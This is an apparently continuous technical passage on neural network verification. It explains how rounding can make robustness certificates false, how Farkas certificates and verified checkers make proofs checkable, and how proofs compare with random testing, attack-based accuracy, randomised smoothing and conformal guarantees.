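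The result changed when Murray assumed an adversary who controls the network's weights. On a manipulated digit classifier with almost the same accuracy as the original, the certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images at the standard radius, and at least 24 of these certificates were false. For manipulated versions of the other two classifiers, at least 2.5 and 7.9 percent of the certificates were false. The certifier cannot detect the manipulation because it never examines the network's rounding errors. A proof about the exact formula is therefore much better evidence when users have trained the network themselves than when it comes from an untrusted supplier.

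### Including the program's rounding in the proof

One option is to fix the environment. If the classifier always runs with the same number format and order of operations, bound propagation can follow every step exactly. Szász and colleagues expect practically sound verifiers to need strong assumptions of this kind, but they do not propose such a verifier. A proof would apply only to the environment it assumes, so a software update might require a new proof.

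Another option is to verify the code that runs. General software verifiers can analyse C programs, including their rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight such tools on 912 programs with known answers. The programs ranged from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters.

One of the functions was SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|). Computed exactly, it never decreases as x grows, but in single precision it sometimes does. Its computed value is 0.9375 at x = 15, but about 0.9374999 at an x about 0.000003 higher. A proof that the exact function is monotonic would therefore not hold for the program.

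On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11 percent of the programs, an incorrect one on 3 percent, and none on the rest, so about one in five of their verdicts was wrong. Manino and colleagues found that the tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. Supplying code for the mathematical functions that the tools did not fully support made little difference. However, most of the tools did much better in 2024 than in 2023, after the release of an earlier version of the benchmark. For now, a software verifier's "proved" is less reliable than that of a good neural network verifier, even though the software verifier checks the right program.

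Murray's own method keeps the proof about the exact network and adds a bound on the effect of rounding. An input now passes only if its score is high enough to cover both L·ε and the largest possible rounding errors at the input and everywhere within ε of it. A larger L could not account for rounding, because rounding can change a score by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. The method must also rule out overflow, where a number becomes too large for its format.

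The new certifier rejected every certificate that Murray had shown to be false. It takes milliseconds per input on an ordinary processor, and it certified nearly as many inputs as before on every model except the CIFAR-10 one. On that model, measuring the network's rounding errors in higher precision before deployment recovered most of the loss. The method covers fully connected networks with ReLU and similar activations, but not smooth ones such as the sigmoid. Murray proved the theory in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but the certifier used in the experiments is a separate Python program without a formal proof, so a bug in it could still produce a false certificate.

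Fixed-point arithmetic avoids much of the problem by using whole numbers with a fixed scale. In hundredths, the toy network's inputs at the corner (0.95, 0.05) are 95 and 5. Then z = 90, h1 = 90, h2 = 40 and the score is 90 − 2·40 − 10 = 0, so the program declines, which matches the formula. Whole numbers add up to the same total in any order, as long as the total does not overflow. Multiplying by fractional weights still requires rounding, but the error has a known limit, and Szász and colleagues note that this makes practically sound verification possible.

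Many deployed networks use 8-bit whole numbers to save memory and energy. Good conversion methods largely preserve accuracy, but a proof about the original network does not carry over to the converted one. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that verifying whole-number networks also requires tools such as solvers for bit operations or integer programming, rather than the mainstream verifiers.

Rounding is less of a problem for tree ensembles. A single tree only compares features with thresholds, and a random forest that decides by vote only adds whole numbers. Rounding can still matter when a feature is almost exactly at a threshold and the verifier and the program store it in different formats. Boosted ensembles add fractional scores, so the order of addition can change a very close decision.

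### A certificate for two constraints

Bugs and rounding errors in the verifier have a more general remedy. The verifier can write down its proof as a certificate, and a simpler program can check it. A counterexample already serves this purpose for a refuted claim. A proof that no counterexample exists is harder to record, but for linear constraints there is a compact format. Consider these two:

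x1 − x2 ≤ 0.8
−2·x1 + 2·x2 ≤ −1.8

Multiplying the first line by 2 and adding the second cancels everything on the left and leaves 0 ≤ −0.2. This is false, so no values of x1 and x2 satisfy both lines. The multipliers (2, 1) are called a Farkas certificate.

Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, gives the general definition. For a list of constraints A·v ≤ b, a certificate is a list of multipliers m with

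m ≥ 0, mᵀA = 0 and mᵀb < 0.

The checker only has to confirm that no multiplier is negative, that the left sides cancel, and that the right sides add up to a negative number. It can do this in exact fractions, without knowing how the verifier found the multipliers. Farkas's lemma guarantees that a certificate exists whenever linear constraints have no solution, and linear programming solvers can produce the multipliers as they work.

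Multipliers can also prove a bound. For example, adding h1 − z ≤ 0 and z ≤ 1, each with multiplier 1, gives h1 ≤ 1. A verifier can use such a certificate to justify the bounds it places on individual neurons.

### A certificate for a split proof

A ReLU network is not linear, so one Farkas certificate is usually not enough. If the verifier splits the problem into cases, each case needs its own certificate. For example, the toy network with b = 0.25 approves everyone in the unit square. A violation would be an input with a score of at most 0, which means h1 − 2·h2 ≤ −0.25. The verifier can split on whether h2 is off or on.

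| Case | Constraint | Reason | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| h2 off | h1 − 2·h2 ≤ −0.25 | violation | 1 |
| h2 off | h2 ≤ 0 | h2 is off | 2 |
| h2 off | −h1 ≤ 0 | a ReLU is never negative | 1 |
| h2 on | h1 − 2·h2 ≤ −0.25 | violation | 1 |
| h2 on | h2 − z ≤ −0.5 | h2 = z − 0.5 | 2 |
| h2 on | z − h1 ≤ 0 | a ReLU is at least its input | 1 |
| h2 on | z ≤ 1 | inputs between 0 and 1 | 1 |

In both cases, the left sides cancel and the right sides add up to −0.25. The checker also confirms that the two cases cover all possibilities, since every ReLU is either off or on. Together, these checks prove that the network approves everyone.

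Larger proofs form a tree in which each branching point records a split and each end point has a Farkas certificate. Gokavarapu proves that a contradiction between constraints on d variables needs at most d + 1 positive multipliers. The certificates in the table use exactly that many.

### Verified checkers

*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) explains that formally verifying a whole neural network verifier is close to infeasible because a mature verifier is a large library that runs on several platforms. Checking the verifier's certificates is a good substitute if the checker is much simpler than the verifier and there are strong reasons to trust the checker.

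In 2022, Omri Isac and colleagues achieved the first of these aims by extending Marabou to produce proof trees with Farkas certificates. However, their checker was part of Marabou, was written in C++ and used floating-point numbers, so it could have bugs and make rounding errors of its own.

Remi Desmartin and colleagues then wrote a checker in Imandra, a theorem prover that can both run code and prove the same code correct. Imandra calculates with exact numbers of any length. According to Komendantskaya, it was the first certified proof checker for neural network verification. Cordeiro and colleagues note that exact arithmetic makes the checker slower. A user might therefore run the fast checker routinely and keep the exact one for claims where an error would have serious consequences.

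If a verified checker accepts a certificate, it no longer matters whether the verifier had a bug or rounded badly. But the certificate still applies only to the exact network and the query that the checker received. It does not cover rounding in the deployed program, and it cannot reveal that someone wrote "and" instead of "or" in the query or that the ONNX file differs from the original network. Cordeiro and colleagues describe the conversion to ONNX as largely manual and unverified.

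### Smaller proofs

Proofs can take up a lot of memory. Besides splitting, Marabou deduces tighter limits for individual neurons and stores each deduction as a lemma with its own certificate. The toy verifier would have needed such a lemma if it had split on h1 instead. With h1 off, z is at most 0, so the input of h2 is at most −0.5 and h2 must be off too. Each lemma comes with one multiplier for each equation in Marabou's description of the network. For an ACAS Xu network with 300 ReLUs, that is about 600 numbers per lemma, although many can be zero.

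Marabou saves lemmas before it can determine whether the final proof will need them. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for removing the unnecessary ones. Whenever Marabou reaches a contradiction at an end point of the tree, the method identifies the limits used in the contradiction and the lemmas those limits came from. It traces those lemmas back in the same way to the original constraints, then removes any lemma that did not come up in the search. A further step looks for a smaller set of lemmas that still supports each conclusion, so that more lemmas can be removed.

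The best version of Isac and colleagues' method made proofs 37 to 82 percent smaller on average, depending on the benchmark, and reduced checking time by 30 to 88 percent, but verification took 7 to 20 percent longer. The method also reduces the memory Marabou needs during the search, because it deletes lemmas as it goes. These figures are relative to Marabou's earlier proof-producing version, so they do not measure how much slower the method is than a verifier that produces no proofs.

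Producing certificates can slow verification considerably, because some of the techniques that make verifiers fast do not yet support them and have to be switched off. One of these is abstraction, which replaces the network with a smaller one that covers all of its possible outputs. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, propose a proof in two parts. One part shows that the smaller network satisfies the claim, and the other shows that it covers the original. Any fast verifier can first search for a small network that works, so the slower proof-producing tool is needed only after one is found. Elboher and colleagues describe the work as preliminary and leave the full implementation and evaluation for later.

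The 2026 competition did not require proofs or award extra points for them. A tool that reported a violation had to supply the input that caused it, but a tool that answered "unsatisfiable" got 10 points without giving any evidence. Most of this work on certificates uses Marabou, which was not among the 13 entrants. Ladner and colleagues describe making proofs compulsory as a "longer term goal".

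## What a proof says that a test score does not

Most evidence about classifiers comes from tests, because a test runs the classifier once and takes milliseconds, while a proof can take minutes or hours. Both can support the statement "this classifier is robust", but a test result supports it only for the inputs tested, and a proof supports it for every input in a specified set.

### Random tests and rare failures

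Suppose a tester draws 3,000 inputs independently from some distribution, and the classifier handles all of them correctly. If its failure rate under that distribution is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5 percent when p is 0.1 percent. The tester can therefore conclude with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 percent. In general, n tests without a failure give an upper bound of about 3/n at the same confidence level, whatever the size or structure of the classifier.

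A conclusion drawn from a test score applies only to the distribution that produced the tests, and the classifier may still fail in rare cases. A proof of stability rules out failure for every input in the perturbation set, without assuming anything about how the inputs are distributed.

As noted earlier, 100 random tests usually miss the toy network's failures at radius 0.21 around (0.75, 0.25), with b = −0.1. A complete verifier returns a counterexample, such as the corner (0.96, 0.04), where the score is −0.02. A tester would need about 1,320 random inputs for a 95 percent chance of finding one. Closer to the critical radius of 0.2, random tests become almost useless:

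| Radius | Share of the square that fails | Chance that 3,000 tests find nothing | Is the approval stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 1 in 441 | 0.1% | no |
| 0.201 | 1 in 40,401 | 93% | no |
| 0.2 | two corner points | 100% | no |
| 0.199 | none | 100% | yes |

At radius 0.201, a tester who tries 3,000 random points will usually see no failures and correctly conclude that the failure rate is below 0.1 percent, but the approval is still unstable. At radius 0.2, only two corners fail, and a random point has zero probability of hitting either. Morettin and colleagues express requirements as "the property holds with probability at least k" and treat ordinary verification as the case k = 1. The approval at radius 0.2 meets the requirement for k = 1 despite its two counterexamples, so that requirement is slightly weaker than a proof for every input.

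Random testing is far less effective when a classifier takes many input numbers. Take a classifier that adds up the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose that lowering every number by ε/10 is just enough to change the label. If a tester changes each number by a random amount between −ε and ε, the changes mostly cancel and the total typically moves by about 32ε. The probability that it falls by the 307ε needed to change the label is below 1 in 10²⁰, whereas a gradient attack would find the failure almost at once.

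The 3/n rule also requires independent random draws, so it does not apply to SobolBox, the sampling-based competition entrant, which spaces its points evenly with a fixed sequence. This spacing may find more violations than random testing, but the tool's description in Ladner and colleagues gives no error probability for its "unsatisfiable" answers.

### Attack-based accuracy and certified accuracy

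Because random changes are so weak, researchers usually test robustness with attacks. Attack-based accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and for which the attack finds no counterexample. It can be too high, since an attack may miss a counterexample, but not too low if every reported counterexample is valid. Certified accuracy has the opposite bias, because a verifier may fail to prove a true claim. The true robust accuracy on the test set therefore lies between them:

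certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ attack-based accuracy.

For the AD-CERT network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the two limits are less than a percentage point apart. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* obtained the upper limit with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. Comparing the two limits is an easy way to catch bugs, because if the attack-based figure were below the certified one for the same network and images, either the verifier or the check on the counterexamples would be wrong.

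A complete verifier can provide both limits on its own. The table shows this for the six networks behind the Challenging Certified Training benchmark, with 10,000 test images each. The images that α,β-CROWN could not verify or disprove might all fail or all be robust, so the certified share is the lower limit, and adding those images to it gives the upper limit. All figures except ε are percentages.

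| Dataset and ε | Network | Accuracy | Certified | Undecided | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 | 72.62 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 | 74.61 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 | 36.83 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 | 35.92 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21 | 27.81 | 2.36 | 30.17 |
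| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89 | 28.35 | 4.01 | 32.36 |

At 2/255, the standard CIFAR-10 network's certified accuracy is almost six points higher than the wide network's. But the wide network might still be more robust, because its true robust accuracy could be as high as 74.61 percent. The ranges of possible robust accuracy also overlap in the other two pairs, so certified accuracy alone does not show which network in a pair is more robust.

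The upper limit from an attack can be much too high. On networks with hidden counterexamples, such as those in SoundnessBench, an attack-based score could be close to perfect even if every claim is false. According to *SoundnessBench* (2024), the benchmark also exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and a 2023 version of Marabou, so the lower limit can be wrong too. The counterexamples are hidden only from today's attacks, so the plan is to retrain the networks if stronger attacks appear.

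### Proofs at tested inputs

Certified accuracy combines proofs with an ordinary statistic. For the standard CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, α,β-CROWN produced 3,549 proofs, each covering the region around one of the 10,000 test photos. The resulting certified accuracy of 35.49 percent is also an estimate of how often a proof would succeed on new photos from the same source, with a sampling error of about 0.9 points at 95 percent confidence. The estimate may be wrong for photos from a different source.

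The 3,549 proofs guarantee nothing about a new photo unless it differs from a tested one by at most 8/255 in every pixel value. Photos of different scenes are almost never that similar. A proof of global robustness would cover new inputs, but researchers have proved this only for small networks and with exemptions for uncertain decisions.

A user can also run the verifier on each new input as it arrives. This works even if an attacker has altered the input. If the alteration is at most ε, the original lies within ε of the altered version, so a proof of stability at the altered version shows that both get the same label. That label may still be wrong, and the user has to wait for the verifier to finish. An input without a proof needs other treatment, such as a human decision.

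### Randomised smoothing

These verifiers usually cannot handle large networks. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem by building a new classifier whose stability follows from a theorem. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes a smoothed classifier g that adds random noise to an input x many times and returns the label that the original classifier f gives most often. The noise in each coordinate is independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ.

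In 2019, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved that if f gives the top label with probability p > 1/2 under this noise, g keeps that label for every change of ℓ2 length below

σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, so σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99 give a radius of 0.58.

The proof uses the f that is easiest to attack among all those with the same p, which is a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to the change. Moving x a distance r towards the boundary lowers the top label's probability from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above one half as long as r is below σ·Φ⁻¹(p). For any other f with the same p, moving x by the same distance lowers the probability no further.

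With σ = 0.1, the toy network approves 99.53 percent of noisy copies of (0.75, 0.25). Since Φ⁻¹(0.9953) is about 2.60, the smoothed network keeps its decision under every change shorter than 0.1 × 2.60 = 0.26. The decision changes at a distance of about 0.28, so the theorem's bound is only slightly below the true distance here.

For a real network, p is unknown and must be estimated from samples. If 9,953 of 10,000 noisy copies lead to approval, a standard calculation (the Clopper–Pearson bound) shows with 99.9 percent confidence that p is at least 99.28 percent. The certified radius shrinks to about 0.24. The remaining 0.1 percent is the probability that the random noise samples produce a bound higher than the true p. This risk applies to each input separately, so 10,000 certified inputs could include about ten false certificates on average.

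Smoothing relies on sampling, but its guarantee covers every change within the radius, including one chosen by an attacker. The samples are used only to estimate p, and the certifier generates their noise itself, so the guarantee requires no assumption about real inputs. However, it applies to the smoothed classifier g, not to the base classifier f alone, and g needs many runs of f for each decision.

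*Position* (2025) gives a more general formula, which also uses an upper bound q on the runner-up's probability:

(σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

With p = 0.6 and q = 0.2, this gives 0.55σ, more than twice the 0.25σ from p alone.

The number of noisy copies sampled limits the radius. At an error probability of 0.1 percent, if all copies get the same label, the simple formula gives a radius of 1.83σ for 200 copies, 2.46σ for 1,000 and only 3.81σ for 100,000. More noise raises the limit but makes the images harder to classify.

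### How far smoothing scales

Smoothing only requires running the classifier, so it works for models of almost any size. Researchers routinely apply it to ImageNet, a large collection of full-size photos. The highest certified accuracies on ImageNet come from pipelines that use diffusion models to remove much of the noise before classification. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) presents a method that is 9 to 12 times faster than these pipelines but certifies fewer ImageNet images.

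*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports a certified accuracy of 5.4 percent on ImageNet at radius 2.0 with σ = 0.25, and 24.8 percent with σ = 0.5. If the radius and σ use the same pixel scale, the basic theorem would require Φ⁻¹(p) = 8 for the first result. No practical number of samples could establish such a high p, so these certificates must depend on further properties of the method.

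*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) uses other kinds of noise to certify changes by their ℓ1 length, the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates. It reports a certified accuracy of 82.7 percent on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ1 radius of 2.0, against 43.7 percent for the best earlier method in its comparison. The method saves time by calculating how noise passes through a linear approximation of the network. But the theorem requires a valid lower bound on p for the real network. If the approximation overestimates p, the certificate can be false, so the gain is guaranteed only if the calculation also bounds the approximation error.

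*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies smoothing to a large language model that detects intrusions in network traffic. In every test, the smoothed model's accuracy under attack was higher than its certified accuracy, by up to 30 percentage points on one dataset. The paper attributes this gap to its use of only 200 noisy copies, which keeps the bound on p low. Another possible reason is that the attacks were weak, since they were designed against a boosted tree ensemble and may not have transferred well to the language model.

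### Conformal guarantees

Conformal inference turns a sample of a network's outputs into a range that will probably contain the next output. For the toy network at radius 0.201, it could work as follows:

1. Choose a distribution over the square, for example one that makes every point equally likely.
2. Draw 8,000 inputs and record their scores.
3. Take the second-lowest score as the limit.
4. If the limit is above zero, report that the network approves.

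The limit can be misleading only if too few samples come from the lowest-scoring part of the square. With 8,000 samples, about eight should fall into the lowest 0.1 percent, and the probability that at most one does is 0.3 percent. The tester therefore has 99.7 percent confidence that the coverage, the share of the square that scores no lower than the limit, is at least 99.9 percent.

At this radius, the classifier approves all 8,000 samples in about 82 percent of runs, and the method then reports success. The stated coverage is correct, since only one point in 40,401 fails, but an attacker can still choose a failing corner directly.

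*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) scales this idea up to segmentation networks, which assign a label to every pixel. A street photo of 720 by 960 pixels needs 691,200 labels. If each label had an error probability of 0.1 percent, the probabilities would add up to far more than 1 and give no guarantee for the whole image. Hashemi and colleagues therefore bound all the outputs together. They enclose the outputs for about 4,000 sampled inputs in a convex region. They then measure how far the outputs for a separate set of 8,000 samples lie from the nearest points of a simplified version of that region, and widen the region accordingly.

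They obtained 99.9 percent coverage with 99.7 percent confidence for three networks with 5 to 15 million parameters, in 6 to 18 minutes on average. For a network with 66 million parameters, they used a simpler method with 921 samples, which took 3.5 minutes but lowered the coverage to 99 percent. The running time depends mainly on how long the network takes to process the samples, so the number of unfixed ReLUs does not matter.

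These guarantees depend on the distribution chosen in the first step. In one experiment, Hashemi and colleagues let an "adversary" darken bright pixels by varying amounts. Their result covers amounts drawn at random from the chosen distribution, but a real adversary would pick the most harmful amounts.

The verifier NNV has included a conformal mode since 2025, and Kaulen and colleagues quote its developers' warning that it gives "only probabilistic guarantees". Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) used this mode in *NNV3* to check three claims about TinyYOLO, a small object detector. It returned "unsatisfiable" on all three in about two minutes each, with coverage and confidence of 99.9 percent from 9,230 samples. They note that the computed set may omit the outputs of some inputs. NNV and n2v can also use such methods in the competition, but the published totals do not separate probabilistic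 answers from proofs.

| Method | Covers every input in the set | Needs an input distribution | Typical error probability | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 clean random tests | no | yes | 5%, for a failure rate below 0.1% | any model one can run |
| Gradient attack | no | no | unknown | any model with usable gradients |
| Randomised smoothing | yes, for the smoothed classifier | no | 0.1% per input | ImageNet classifiers, a language model |
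| Conformal inference | no | yes | 0.1–0.3%, for 99.9% coverage | 5 to 15 million parameters |
| Proof | yes | no | none, if the verifier is sound | up to 138 million parameters, for very small sets |

### What testing can measure

Researchers measured the 57.19 percent accuracy in the table of six networks by comparing the network's labels with labels from people. No proof could have established that figure, because a proof would need a formal definition of "picture of a cat". Testers can also check whether a translation is natural or a medical summary leaves out something important without defining either formally, as long as someone can judge each result.

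Tests also include changes that nobody thought to specify. Photos from a real road contain fog, dirt on the lens and unusual vehicles, while a perturbation set usually contains slightly altered versions of one clean photo. A classifier could be provably stable around every test photo and still fail in fog. A test with enough foggy photos would reveal this.

Testing also scales to larger models. The large language models in wide use are too big for today's verifiers, so testing is often the only option.

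Morettin and colleagues add that hard guarantees are sometimes impractical or unnecessary. If the threat is random sensor noise rather than a "rational attacker", it may be enough for a decision to stay the same with high probability.

Proofs have the clearest advantage over tests when failures are rare. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 108,000 an hour, so a failure rate of 0.1 percent would mean 108 failures an hour on average. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion would take about three billion random tests without a failure, and the result would apply only as long as the conditions stayed the same. A single proof over a suitable set of inputs can rule out these failures whatever the conditions. That set is easy to describe for a network with five inputs, such as those in ACAS Xu, but it is much harder to describe a set that contains the pictures a camera will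 actually take.

Tumlin and colleagues describe probabilistic verification as a middle ground between exact methods, which have limited scalability, and testing, which offers no guarantees. This understates the value of random testing, because 3,000 independent tests without a failure do give a statistical bound on the failure rate. They don't prove stability, however, because stability is a claim about every input.

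### An attacker, an auditor and an applicant

An attacker chooses the input, so a low average failure rate offers little protection. A proof at x rules out every attack within P(x), including methods that nobody has invented yet. Attack-based accuracy covers only the attacks that testers have tried, and can fall when someone publishes a better one. But the proof does not cover inputs outside P(x). For example, a proof that covers slight changes to every pixel does not rule out an attack that puts a large sticker on a stop sign. *Position* argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security.

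An auditor who wants to know how often something happens, such as approvals or errors among real customers, can estimate it from a random sample, as VeriFair does for group fairness. But a lender that decides a million applications a year with a failure rate just under 0.1 percent could still treat almost 1,000 people wrongly. If the law allows no exceptions, for instance for decisions that depend on ethnicity alone, the auditor needs a proof that covers all applicants or a single counterexample. A proof requires the classifier's parameters, which a company may refuse to share, while testing requires only permission to run the classifier.

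Checking an applicant's own record shows whether she would get the same decision if her recorded gender changed, which she can't learn from the fact that 89 percent of other people would. She also needs to know which changes the check allowed. In Tumlin and colleagues' FairNNV experiments on a small network, the share of people whose decisions were certified fell from 89 percent when only the protected attribute changed to 22 percent when other features could also shift by up to 0.1. The first check took less than a second per person and the second about 5.5 seconds, so a lender with a network of this size could run either for everyone who applies.
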